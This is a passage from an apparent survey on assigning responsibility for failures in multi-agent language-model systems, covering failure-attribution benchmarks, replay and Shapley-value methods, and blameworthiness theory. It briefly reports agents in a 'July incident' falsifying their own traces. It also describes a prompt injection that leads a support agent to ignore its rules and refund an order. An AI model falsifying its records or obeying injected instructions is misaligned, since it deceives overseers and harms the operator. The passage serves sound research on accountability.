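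The single ban gives the factories more freedom to negotiate their own schedule, but it does not ensure that the fish survive. Shi and Naumov's distinction also applies to the two counters. Suppose B orders the larger of their two figures, and a rule requires C2 to recount before reporting more than 100 boxes. Assume a recount is always correct. If both report 400, C2 has broken the rule. If C2 follows the rule and C reports 400, C is responsible because a correct report would have ensured a correct order. The clinic can still lose $3,600, but it will know which operator to approach.

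Finding the smallest set of bans that leaves no gap is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. Shi and Naumov give an efficient method that needs at most n times as many bans as the smallest set, where n is the number of agents. This guarantee is useful for three factories but too loose to help much with a network of a thousand agents. They also prove that, if a widely studied conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient method can do much better in general.

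### When no agent can guarantee success

Real agents often try to do the right thing and fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses probabilities to account for this. For example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Neither could have guaranteed safety, so a definition of responsibility that requires such a guarantee would hold neither car responsible.

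Mu and Najib instead measure how much each car's choice raised the chance of a crash, and combine the results using the Shapley value. The first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, for a total of 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that both cars would have failed to stop even if both had braked, and neither car is responsible for it.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these figures divide up a fixed total. They also assign more responsibility for not trying to the car that was better able to stop. This may create a bad incentive, because the first car's owner could halve its responsibility by fitting worse brakes. If its chance of stopping had been only 40%, the same formula would give each car 0.32, and 0.36 would count as unavoidable. To prevent this, the model would have to include the owner's choice of brakes as a further move.

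### Knowing what each agent could do and what it knew

All these calculations start from a description of the agents, their options and how their actions combine. Chockler and Halpern assume that the analyst knows all the relevant facts when working out responsibility, and handle uncertainty in their measure of blame. Duijf and Van De Putte assume that every member knows the decision procedure. Mu and Najib's calculation requires the probability of each result. These assumptions are reasonable for a committee with written rules, but they hold less well for open networks of language-model agents.

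An analyst may not know which agents were involved. An agent reached through A2A can delegate its work without telling the client, so a tree may show one counter when there were three. If B's operator does not know that C2 exists, it cannot tell whether C's degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2.

The agents' options are also hard to list. A factory in Shi and Naumov's example has three options, but an agent that can write messages and run code has an enormous number. In the July incident, nobody would have put the agents' message board in a decision tree beforehand, and few of the agents considered alerting a human. If an analyst counts every action an agent could physically have taken, almost any agent could have prevented almost anything, but counting only the actions it considered lets an agent escape responsibility by failing to consider alternatives. It seems better to count the actions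 a competent agent would have considered, though somebody has to set that standard.

A language model does not come with a list of the situations it considers possible and their probabilities, so there is no direct way to put its beliefs into Chockler and Halpern's formula. But a complete trace can show exactly which messages an agent received before it acted, which makes it easier than with a human to establish what the agent had been told, and therefore what it should have known.

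The degree of 1/2 for each counter depends on imagining that one was right while the other was wrong. If C and C2 run on the same model and read the same records, that may be no more realistic than Billy missing the bottle. It would then make more sense to treat their shared fault as a single cause, with a degree of 1, and look at who supplied the model or the records.

Designers can make the assumptions more realistic by limiting what agents can do. If D can only pay for an order or refuse it, and must refuse any order above 100 boxes without a person's approval, its part of the tree is small enough for an analyst to check. B is harder to limit because its usefulness depends on its freedom to decide how to get the gloves.

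## Who&When: finding the responsible agent from the record

The formal models start from a list of what each agent could have done, but someone investigating a real failure usually has only the trace of the run that went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark introduced in May 2025, tests language models on this kind of investigation. In this task, which researchers call failure attribution, the model reads the trace of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent ("who") and the step at which that agent made the decisive error ("when").

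In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe one run in which a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. A browsing agent fetched one ranking at step 12. At step 16 an assistant agent compared the two and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, although the film was in the table. At step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The failure became visible only then, but the benchmark puts the decisive error at step 16.

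### What counts as the decisive error

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the benchmark's definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, correct the action at step i, and let the rest of the run unfold from there. Call the new run τ(i). Step i is a decisive error if Z(τ(i)) = 0, meaning that the correction would have saved the run. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

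i* = min { i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

Who&When applies the simple counterfactual test and breaks ties by choosing the agent that acted first. This rule changes the result in the glove order, where Jiang and Naumov's definition makes both B and C responsible, but Who&When names only C because C acted first.

The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on web research and general reasoning tasks. In 126 of the runs, software assembled the team of agents, and these runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from hand-designed systems and average 51.6 steps. Three experts annotated the logs, marking the cases they were unsure about and settling those by discussion.

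*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that Who&When defines the error counterfactually but takes its labels from inspecting logs. Nobody reran the tasks with the supposed error corrected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to labeling from logs in general, because a reader of a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. A high score on Who&When therefore shows that a model agrees with expert readers, but not that correcting the step would have made the run succeed.

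### Three ways to read a log

The benchmark's creators tried three methods, which differ in how much of the log the model sees at a time. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, later reran all three with newer models. These are their results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where tokens are the units of text that the model reads and writes:

| Method | Right agent | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces | Tokens per trace |
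|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 60.3% | 23.8% | 3.4% | 8,400 |
| Step by step | 45.1% | 32.5% | 20.7% | 111,100 |
| Search by halves | 41.3% | 4.8% | 12.1% | 14,700 |

The **all-at-once** method gives the model the whole log in one prompt. The log shows how the run ended and what each agent contributed, which helps the model identify the responsible agent, but the model must also pick out one step from a long text. On the 58 long traces, it identified the right agent 35 times and the right step only twice, so in at least 33 cases it chose the right agent but the wrong step.

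In the **step-by-step** method, the model reads the log one step at a time, decides whether the latest step contains the error, and stops at the first "yes". It examines each step more closely but without the later steps, so it can stop at an early mistake that a later agent corrected. It also rereads the growing log at every step, which is why it used about 13 times as many tokens as reading the whole log at once.

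In search by halves, the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step remains. A log of 52 steps takes about six decisions, and the method cannot recover from a wrong one. If each decision were right 80% of the time, the chance of getting all six right would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The first decision is also among the hardest, because an error in the first half often shows up only in the second. Results depended heavily on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the method found 36.5% of the error steps in short traces.

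In the original tests of 2025, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

### Scores in late 2026

Newer methods do much better. Deng and colleagues used the model GLM-5.2 and found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 52.7%. Luo and colleagues reached 69.6% and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Both teams' methods follow information from agent to agent. CoLFA, the method of Luo and colleagues, starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs and distinctive numbers or names that recur in the log. In a longer version of the glove order, it could use an unusual figure such as 400 to trace D's payment back to C's count. DeFA has a model draw a graph showing which earlier results each step used, then trace how each suspicious step affected the outcome.

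It is harder to say how much of the progress comes from better models. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it still found only 17.9% of the steps. But *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for recent commercial models with plain prompting. Claude Opus 5 found 51% of the steps in short traces and 36% in long ones, though the long set appears to contain only 28 traces.

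Zheng and colleagues also argue that a model's internal activations contain information that its answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small Qwen model, and it picked the right step in 48% of short traces, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because the classifier was trained on labelled examples from the benchmark and could have learned the annotators' habits.

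The highest scores come from artificial errors. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), these were made by injecting an error into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This is good evidence that the labelled step caused the failure. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on such runs. They also trained the same design separately on natural failures and tested it on those.

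| Benchmark | Failed runs | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 natural | DeFA | 52.7% |
| LongRCA | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | CoLFA | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro | 300 with injected errors | DeFA | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 with injected errors | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | RecordRoute | 27.1% |

RecordRoute's fall from 90.9% to 27.1% exaggerates the difference between artificial and natural errors, because it had far fewer natural failures to learn from. DeFA, which needs no such training, also did much worse on natural failures. Run length probably explains part of DeFA's gap. Text runs average about six recorded steps in Who&When Pro and 22 in Who&When, so a random guess is more likely to be right in Who&When Pro.

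Long traces remain difficult. On LongRCA, the best method located the error to within five steps only 36% of the time. The method was not given the correct answer to the task, which Luo and colleagues did supply for Who&When. A real investigator may or may not have that answer. The clinic knows that it needed 40 boxes, but a client who commissions a market forecast may not know the right answer for years.

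### What fuller traces change

Who&When's logs record what the agents produced but leave out most of what they received, such as their instructions and the exact messages they could see. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer could not reliably find the fault from the log in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three systems. Its traces include each agent's inputs, configuration and exchanges with tools.

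An AI agent that could search the full trace found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the outputs. Removing the inputs alone lowered accuracy more than removing the descriptions of the system and its agents. Letting the investigating agent rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

The glove order shows why inputs matter. A log of outputs would show C reporting 400 boxes, B telling D to pay for 400, and D paying. B would appear to have simply passed on what C reported. Only B's instructions reveal that it had a procedure for comparing orders and didn't follow it. A list of actions doesn't record omissions, so a reader has to know what the agent was supposed to do to notice one.

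Some errors were hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, the investigating agent located 52% of errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes stay hidden until something else fails. If so, reading traces this way is least likely to catch mistakes by the agent that assigns the work.

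Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant for developers who can inspect their whole system. In a mesh that spans several companies, a client cannot see the inputs to other operators' agents, so the clinic's investigator would probably start with a record closer to a Who&When log.

### One trace, two culprits

Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible way of continuing the run would still have failed. If an early mistake is recoverable because a later agent has the job of catching it, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent misses it.

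Suppose the trace of the glove order has five steps, D carries out every payment instruction it receives, and nobody can reverse a payment.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Asks B to restock gloves |
| 2 | B | Asks C how many boxes the clinic needs |
| 3 | C | Reports 400 instead of 40 |
| 4 | B | Skips the comparison and tells D to pay for 400 |
| 5 | D | Pays |

Under Who&When's definition, C is responsible for the failure because of step 3, where a correct count would have saved the run and before which no step contains an error. But B could still have compared the order with past ones after step 3. Failure became inevitable at step 4, so B is responsible under the other definition.

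The second definition depends on which continuations are feasible. If D can refuse a payment, the loss was still avoidable after step 4, and the formula, taken literally, would attribute it to D at step 5. Chen and colleagues would presumably reject this result, because they say attribution should consider roles and D has no duty to check quantities. But then somebody has to establish each agent's duties before applying the formula.

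Each definition also has an odd consequence when one agent is supposed to catch another's errors. Under Who&When's rule, B can skip its check every day and never be the responsible agent, as long as correcting an earlier agent's error would have prevented the failure. Under the inevitability rule, C can keep miscounting without being responsible if it was B's job to catch the errors. An operator who used only the first rule to decide what to fix would keep repairing the agents that make the errors, while one who used only the second would keep repairing the checks.

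### When readers disagree

People can also disagree about a trace even when they use the same instructions. In TraceElephant's first round of annotation, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases and settled on one answer for each.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that forcing a single answer throws away useful information. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to independently mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

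Some of these disagreements concern how the agents should have approached the task. If one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code, the two will place the first mistake at different steps. Other disagreements may arise because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. A stricter expert would mark more steps even if all three agreed on the most serious error, so the figures don't show that experts disagree about the decisive step in 56% of cases.

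In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and score a model by how closely its ranking matches. On the longer traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for random guessing. Combining models from different companies raised the best score to about 0.50. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at attribution than they are. That is plausible where a model chose a defensible step and received no credit. But their score gives partial credit, so it isn't directly comparable to the share of exactly correct answers on Who&When.

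A more basic problem with requiring a single answer is that sometimes no single correction would have saved the run. For example, if C and C2 both wrongly report 400 boxes and B orders the larger figure, B still orders 400 when only one report is corrected to a lower number. Unless B's rule for choosing between the figures is an error, no step is decisive under Who&When's definition.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Its example is a Who&When run in which agents had to find the missing character in a piece of code. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution at step 12. The method rated correcting step 8 or 9 as helpful but not sufficient, and selected step 12. This seems reasonable,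 since the assistant could have reported that it lacked information.

Their way of measuring the reduction is less convincing. A model predicts how the run would have gone with all the steps up to a given point corrected, and the method credits each step with the further improvement from correcting it. If C reports before C2, correcting C's figure adds nothing, because C2's figure still leads B to order 400. Correcting C2's figure then fixes the order, so C2 gets all the blame because it reported second, although both agents made the same mistake. If B ordered the smaller figure, C would get all the blame because it reported first.

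Wang and colleagues' method found 45% of the labelled steps in short traces and 21% in long ones, averaged over six models. These scores are weak evidence of how well it handles joint causes, because Who&When has only one accepted answer per run.

### Finding a fault and finding someone answerable

A developer reads a trace to learn what to change so that the system works next time, while an injured client reads it to learn who should explain the loss and perhaps pay for it.

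A wrong diagnosis does fairly little harm to a developer, who can test a repair and discard it if it fails. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with that system's usual procedure, even though DeFA misses the labelled step in about half of the Who&When runs. Errors this frequent would be alarming in a dispute. Even an accuracy of 72.3% in identifying the agent means that more than one accusation in four falls on the wrong one. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it to judge or assign accountability automatically.

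The best way to repair the system may also be to change a part that did nothing wrong. Requiring a person's approval before D accepts orders above 100 boxes would be sensible, but it wouldn't make D or its operator answerable for the first loss.

Conversely, the people most answerable may not appear in the trace. Someone wrote B's instructions, chose C to do the counting, and decided that B could skip its check. Who&When can name only an agent that acted in the log. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that searches more widely for the cause. It examines the tools, the written procedures and the automated judge as well as the model, and where feasible it replays the case with one of these components changed. If it can't isolate the cause, it records "multi-cause or unknown". Benchmarks that require one name for every failure give developers no reason to build methods that use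 such a label.

Some methods also contain judgements about responsibility that look like technical details. When several corrections might have saved a run, Liao and colleagues use preset rules to decide which agent is at fault, for example the one that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. A developer can choose whichever rule leads to the best repairs. But B's and C's operators would have opposite interests in that choice, so a method that one of them had configured could not settle a dispute between them.

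They would also control much of the evidence. The benchmarks rely on accurate traces, but some agents in the July incident falsified theirs, and an operator could hand over an incomplete log. If B's operator withheld B's instructions, the clinic's investigator would see C's wrong count but could not tell that B should have checked it.

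## Causal Agent Replay: finding the responsible agent by running the task again

Someone who reads a trace has to guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), published in June, tests this by rerunning the task from the step in question and counting how often the failure recurs.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and give a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends the customer a polite reply. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision made one step earlier, so a developer who blamed the refund step would probably fix the wrong thing.

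### Redrawing one decision

A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent in the same position may decide differently next time. The method uses this variation to test each step.

1. Restore everything the agent could see just before the step, keeping all earlier steps as they were.
2. Have the same model make that one decision again.
3. Let the run continue to its end, with fresh decisions at every later step.
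4. Repeat this many times and record the share of runs that end badly.
5. Compare that share with the original run, which failed, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The interval matters because a few reruns give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 2 out of 10 fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. If 20 out of 100 fail, the range narrows to 13% to 29%.

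In the glove order, suppose that C miscounts in 10% of runs and B skips its comparison in 20%, independently of each other. The comparison always catches a large error, and D always pays.

| Decision redrawn | Kept from the original run | Reruns that lose $3,600 | Fall from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for gloves | Nothing | 2% | 98 points |
| C reports 400 | The requests from A and B | 2% | 98 points |
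| B skips the comparison | Those requests and C's figure | 20% | 80 points |
| D pays | Everything before the payment | 100% | 0 points |

Redrawing A's request prevents as many losses as redrawing C's miscount, even though A did nothing wrong. Every decision after the request also runs again, so C gets another chance to count and B gets another chance to check. A large effect measured at an early step may therefore come from a later one.

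Shah handles this by looking for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. In this example, that step is B's decision to skip the comparison, the last step where another try could have saved the run. This result fits TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step but not Who&When's, which identifies C.

The answer can depend on how many reruns the investigator does. If D refused a payment of this kind 2% of the time, 20 reruns would probably include no refusals, but 2,000 would include about 40, enough to make D the point of commitment.

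Redrawing a decision also detects only errors that the agent sometimes avoids. If B skipped its comparison every time, redrawing that decision would change nothing and the rule would pick C. If C also misread the stock the same way every time, no step would show any effect. Shah's software can instead force a particular action, such as making the comparison, but then somebody has to decide what the right action was.

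### How well replay has worked so far

Shah tested the method on two artificial models built so that the correct answer was known. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the method identified it. The other, which fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, tests the division of responsibility described below. Shah also demonstrated the method on a support agent with simulated tools, but did not test it on a collection of real failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah proposes measuring how often a replay reproduces the original actions but reports no figure for it.

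*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides better evidence that replay can work with language models, using the simulated back office of an online retailer. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and replaces the action there, and the original agent continues from that point five times. Canale and Soulis also have the agent continue five times from its own original action, since it might succeed on a second try without the replacement.

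The test used 62 failures that recurred reliably. The two researchers had discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because their outcomes were too unstable. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but there were five failures that no model repaired. Making a strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, which supports Shah's warning about blaming the final action.

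Each of these runs had only one agent. For runs with several agents, the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which keeps the earlier conversation fixed and samples alternatives to one agent's message. Canale and Soulis also note that a step where a repair works may not be the earliest cause. For example, making B check the order would prevent the loss, but C would still have miscounted.

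### Dividing a loss with the Shapley value

Changing one step at a time gives misleading results when errors combine. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result by averaging each member's added effect over all orders of joining. For agent i in a set N of n agents, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of agents that excludes i. The term v(S) is the loss when the agents in S make their errors and all the others act correctly. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of S come before i.

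In the original glove order, an error by B or C alone costs nothing, and both errors together cost $3,600. With two agents, each fraction is ½, so B's share is

φ_B = ½ × [v({B}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({B, C}) − v({C})] = ½ × $0 + ½ × $3,600 = $1,800

C's share is the same. In the variant with two counters, B orders the larger of their two figures, both of which are wrong, so either error alone costs $3,600. Whichever counter joins first adds the full loss and the other adds nothing, so each again averages $1,800.

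| Case | One error alone | Both errors | Shapley share of each | Saved by correcting only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C miscounts and B skips its check | $0 | $3,600 | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| C and C2 both miscount | $3,600 | $3,600 | $1,800 | $0 |

If the clinic charged each agent the amount that correcting that agent alone would have saved, B and C would owe a total of $7,200, twice the loss, and the two counters would owe nothing.

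*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The shares add up to the total, agents with the same effect get the same share, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing. D therefore gets nothing if it has to pay whatever B tells it to. But if D could have refused, and the analyst counts paying as a third necessary error, B, C and D each get $1,200, which cuts B's and C's shares by a third although neither behaved differently.

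Shah applies the formula to steps instead of agents, and redraws the decisions outside S instead of correcting them. In the artificial test, where the failure required errors at two steps, the exact value was 0.455 for each step, and the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45. A third, irrelevant step scored about zero. The remaining 0.09 was the chance that both steps would go wrong again.

With this comparison, an agent's error counts for less the more often the agent makes it. In the glove order, with the error rates assumed above, C's miscount gets 0.54 and B's skipped check gets 0.44, even though B errs twice as often as C. If B skipped its check every time, it would get zero and C would get 0.90. Comparing the agents with correct behaviour avoids this, so the $1,800 shares do not depend on how often B or C errs.

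### The cost of every combination

An exact calculation needs the outcome for every possible group of agents, and n agents can form 2ⁿ groups. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, and twenty can form more than a million. Since language models' outputs vary from run to run, the investigator must also run each group many times.

To keep this manageable, the investigator samples some orders at random, adds the agents one at a time in each order, and averages the change each agent makes. For twenty agents, 200 random orders require about 4,200 group evaluations instead of more than a million. The result is an estimate, and halving its error takes about four times as many orders. Shah also pairs each order with its reverse, so a step that comes early in one comes late in the other. With only B and C, a single pair gives the exact answer.

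### Valuing runs that never happened

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object that all these calculations depend on altered runs. If an investigator removes one agent, the others may write different messages, so the change in the result mixes the removed agent's contribution with the others' reactions. An agent's contribution also depends on when it acts and who uses its output, which a list of group members doesn't show.

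Their alternative uses only the run that took place. A language model identifies the pieces of information behind the final result and the earlier pieces that each one drew on. Software then finds which groups of agents were sufficient to produce each part of the result and applies the Shapley formula to those groups. In a medical example, agents A and B together supported a diagnosis worth 10 points, and agent C alone also supported it, so C gets 6.67 points and A and B get 1.67 each.

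On 50 medical questions with three agents, Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with Shapley values computed by running every group of agents. Their scores had an average total error of 6.61 points per question, compared with 15.08 for removing one agent at a time. Their method needed about 14 model calls per question, while running every group needed 96. With four agents, the figures were 14 and 207. These conditions were favourable because the agents worked independently, without reacting to one another.

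The objection is persuasive when the aim is to give agents credit for a particular run. It is weaker when the aim is to assign responsibility, because whether the clinic would have lost money if B had checked the order is a question about a run that never happened. Jiang and colleagues themselves used altered runs to check their method. They removed the supposed sources of 160 pieces of information, had the agents answer again, and confirmed the link in 149 cases.

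A method that follows information through one run also has trouble with omissions. The payment for 400 boxes drew on C's figure, B's instruction and D's action, so the method would probably assign those three agents $1,200 each. If the analysis also included A's request, each of the four would get $900. The method can't trace the comparison that B failed to make, because nothing in the run's content corresponds to it. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive measures of responsibility. In one case they found, an agent that only formatted the final answer had a low score, but deliberately corrupting that agent caused a large drop in quality.

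### Faults outside the agents

Sometimes a task fails even though no agent made a mistake. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that handles a problem with a customer's payment. It checks the payment processor several times, sees no sign that the money has arrived, and closes the case. The payment had settled, but the message reporting it got lost, so the customer paid and never receives the goods.

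Sharma uses a simulated payment system in which it is possible to repair each lost, late or duplicated message and run the episode again. This allows an exact division of the loss into three parts:

- **Infrastructure:** the actual loss minus the loss with every message repaired.
- **Decisions:** the loss with every message repaired minus what the best available procedure would have lost in the same conditions.
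- **Remainder:** what that best procedure would still have lost.

One rule-based procedure lost an average of $213.63 per episode. Infrastructure accounted for 75.1% of the loss, the procedure's decisions for 10.2%, and the remainder for 14.7%. The parts can also be negative. Faults reduced the losses of a procedure that shipped goods at the first sign of payment, because a missing message sometimes prevented a shipment it shouldn't have made.

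In a further test, Sharma planted known causes in 545 episodes, 365 in the infrastructure and 180 in the agent's decisions. A method that could change only the agent's actions had no way to represent a lost message, so it blamed the agent every time, including for $114,383.40 of losses that infrastructure had caused.

Sharma based that method on the kinds of change that Causal Agent Replay makes, but did not run Causal Agent Replay. The criticism is slightly too broad, since Shah's software can replace what a tool returned. But its search for the point of commitment redraws only the agent's decisions. If C had reported 400 because the stock system sent it a corrupted record, the search could pick C or B but not the stock system.

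In 70 of the planted episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, as with the two wrong counters. Repairing one message at a time never found the cause. The Shapley calculation always found it but needed about 280 replays per episode. Sharma got the same accuracy with 2.3 replays per episode by searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss. This search is enough to decide what to fix, but it does not assign shares of the loss. Sharma tested fixed procedures, not language models, so one replay always showed the exact effect of a repair, whereas a language-model agent would need many replays.

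### What an investigator cannot run again

A replay is informative only if it starts from the same state as the original run, and this is hard to verify. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position, and adding it removed the differences. The final grade never changed, so it is unclear how often such differences would alter a finding about responsibility.

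Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs without generating the model's decisions again. Only 42 runs matched the original in every output, database change and test result. Resetting the random numbers before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in text. In one case, though, two reconstructions matched on all three measures, but when given the same further commands, one allowed a change to a playlist and the other refused it, because the agent held a different login credential in each.

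In both studies, the researchers controlled the test environment. The clinic could not restore C's state, because C runs at another company, and C's operator would have a stake in the result of a rerun. An investigator could use a stand-in, as Yang and colleagues propose for agents that a calculation leaves out, but the result would depend partly on the stand-in. People are even harder to replay, because a supplier who has heard about the mistaken order cannot be relied on to react as if it were new.

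Some actions are also too costly to repeat. If the clinic reran the glove order 100 times against a real payment service, it could buy thousands of unwanted boxes. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects and uses simulated ones instead. A simulated payment service can show what D would decide, but not whether the clinic's bank would have blocked the payment.

The model may have changed by the time anyone investigates, or the investigators may be unable to run it, as in METR's study of the July incident. Hosted models can also give different answers to the same input, even on their most predictable settings, because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes. Shah found that a model running locally with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. Operators who want to be able to replay a run have to save the model version, instructions and inputs before anything goes wrong.

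### Why a share of the effect is not a share of the blame

In the original glove order, the formula assigns B and C $1,800 each because the loss required both errors. But C may have relied on a stock record it had no reason to doubt, while B ignored its own procedure. The formula still gives them equal shares because it measures only how their errors changed the loss.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add what the agent believed and how costly the alternative was. They compare the agent's action with each alternative, and the highest result is its degree of blameworthiness:

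blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought its action made the bad outcome, and N sets the weight given to cost. If B thought there was a 10% chance that C's figure was badly wrong, and comparing orders had no cost, B's blameworthiness is 0.1. If the comparison would have delayed an urgent order, at a cost equal to half of N, B's blameworthiness falls to 0.05. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. By this definition, neither B nor C intended the clinic's loss.

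Assigning blame is also harder for groups. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman expects the others to overfish and so believes that holding back would change nothing, which leaves him with almost no individual blame. The group's blame depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate. It is low if the fishermen share no language and high if they could easily have agreed on limits.

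Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. The result measures blame only if the total already reflects what the agents believed and what they would have had to give up to act differently. The clinic's $3,600 is an amount of money that reflects neither, so dividing it does not show how much blame each agent deserves.

The shares can also discourage good behaviour, as Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They calculate how much of a loss each group of agents could have avoided by making its best choices while everyone else behaved as before, then apply the Shapley formula to those amounts.

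Suppose C reports 400 boxes and B has no past orders to compare with that number. B can either trust C or place no order, in which case the clinic has to buy gloves elsewhere for an extra $3,000.

| B's choice | Loss | B alone could have saved | C alone could have saved | Together they could have saved | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts C | $3,600 | $600 | $3,600 | $3,600 | $300 | $3,300 |
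| Places no order | $3,000 | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

B saves the clinic $600 by refusing to rely on C, but its own share rises from $300 to $1,500 because C could no longer have prevented the loss by itself.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem while also dividing the whole loss, treating equal agents equally, and assigning no loss to agents that made no difference. They propose a method that reduces the problem by leaving part of the loss unassigned.

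Uncertainty about how the agents behave creates a similar choice. In simulations, calculating shares from the best estimate of each agent's behaviour typically assigned at least one agent too large a share of the loss. Giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence prevented this, but left more of the loss unassigned when the evidence was less certain.

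## Intelligent AI Delegation: liability passed along a chain of contracts

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed agreeing before any work starts who will be liable for a loss, whereas replays and Shapley values divide a loss after it has happened. Each delegation would come with a contract that sets out what the delegatee must do, how the delegator will check it, and who pays if it goes wrong. They report no experiment, and they offer their changes to existing protocols only as illustrations.

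### What the contract contains

Under the framework's rule of contract-first decomposition, an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be checked. In the glove order, B asked C how many boxes the clinic needs. To answer, C has to count the boxes on the shelves and forecast how many gloves the staff will use. Another agent could repeat the count, but nobody can confirm the forecast for weeks, so B would have to separate the count from the forecast under this rule.

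Agents then bid for the work, much as in Smith's contract net, and the delegator can negotiate with them in ordinary language. The agreed terms go into a smart contract, a program that can hold money and release it when set conditions are met. The terms also protect the delegatee, which can renegotiate if circumstances change and receives compensation if the delegator cancels. The contract can name a backup agent that takes over if the delegatee misses a deadline, so B would already have had a replacement, C2, if C had stopped responding.

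### Narrowing permissions at each step

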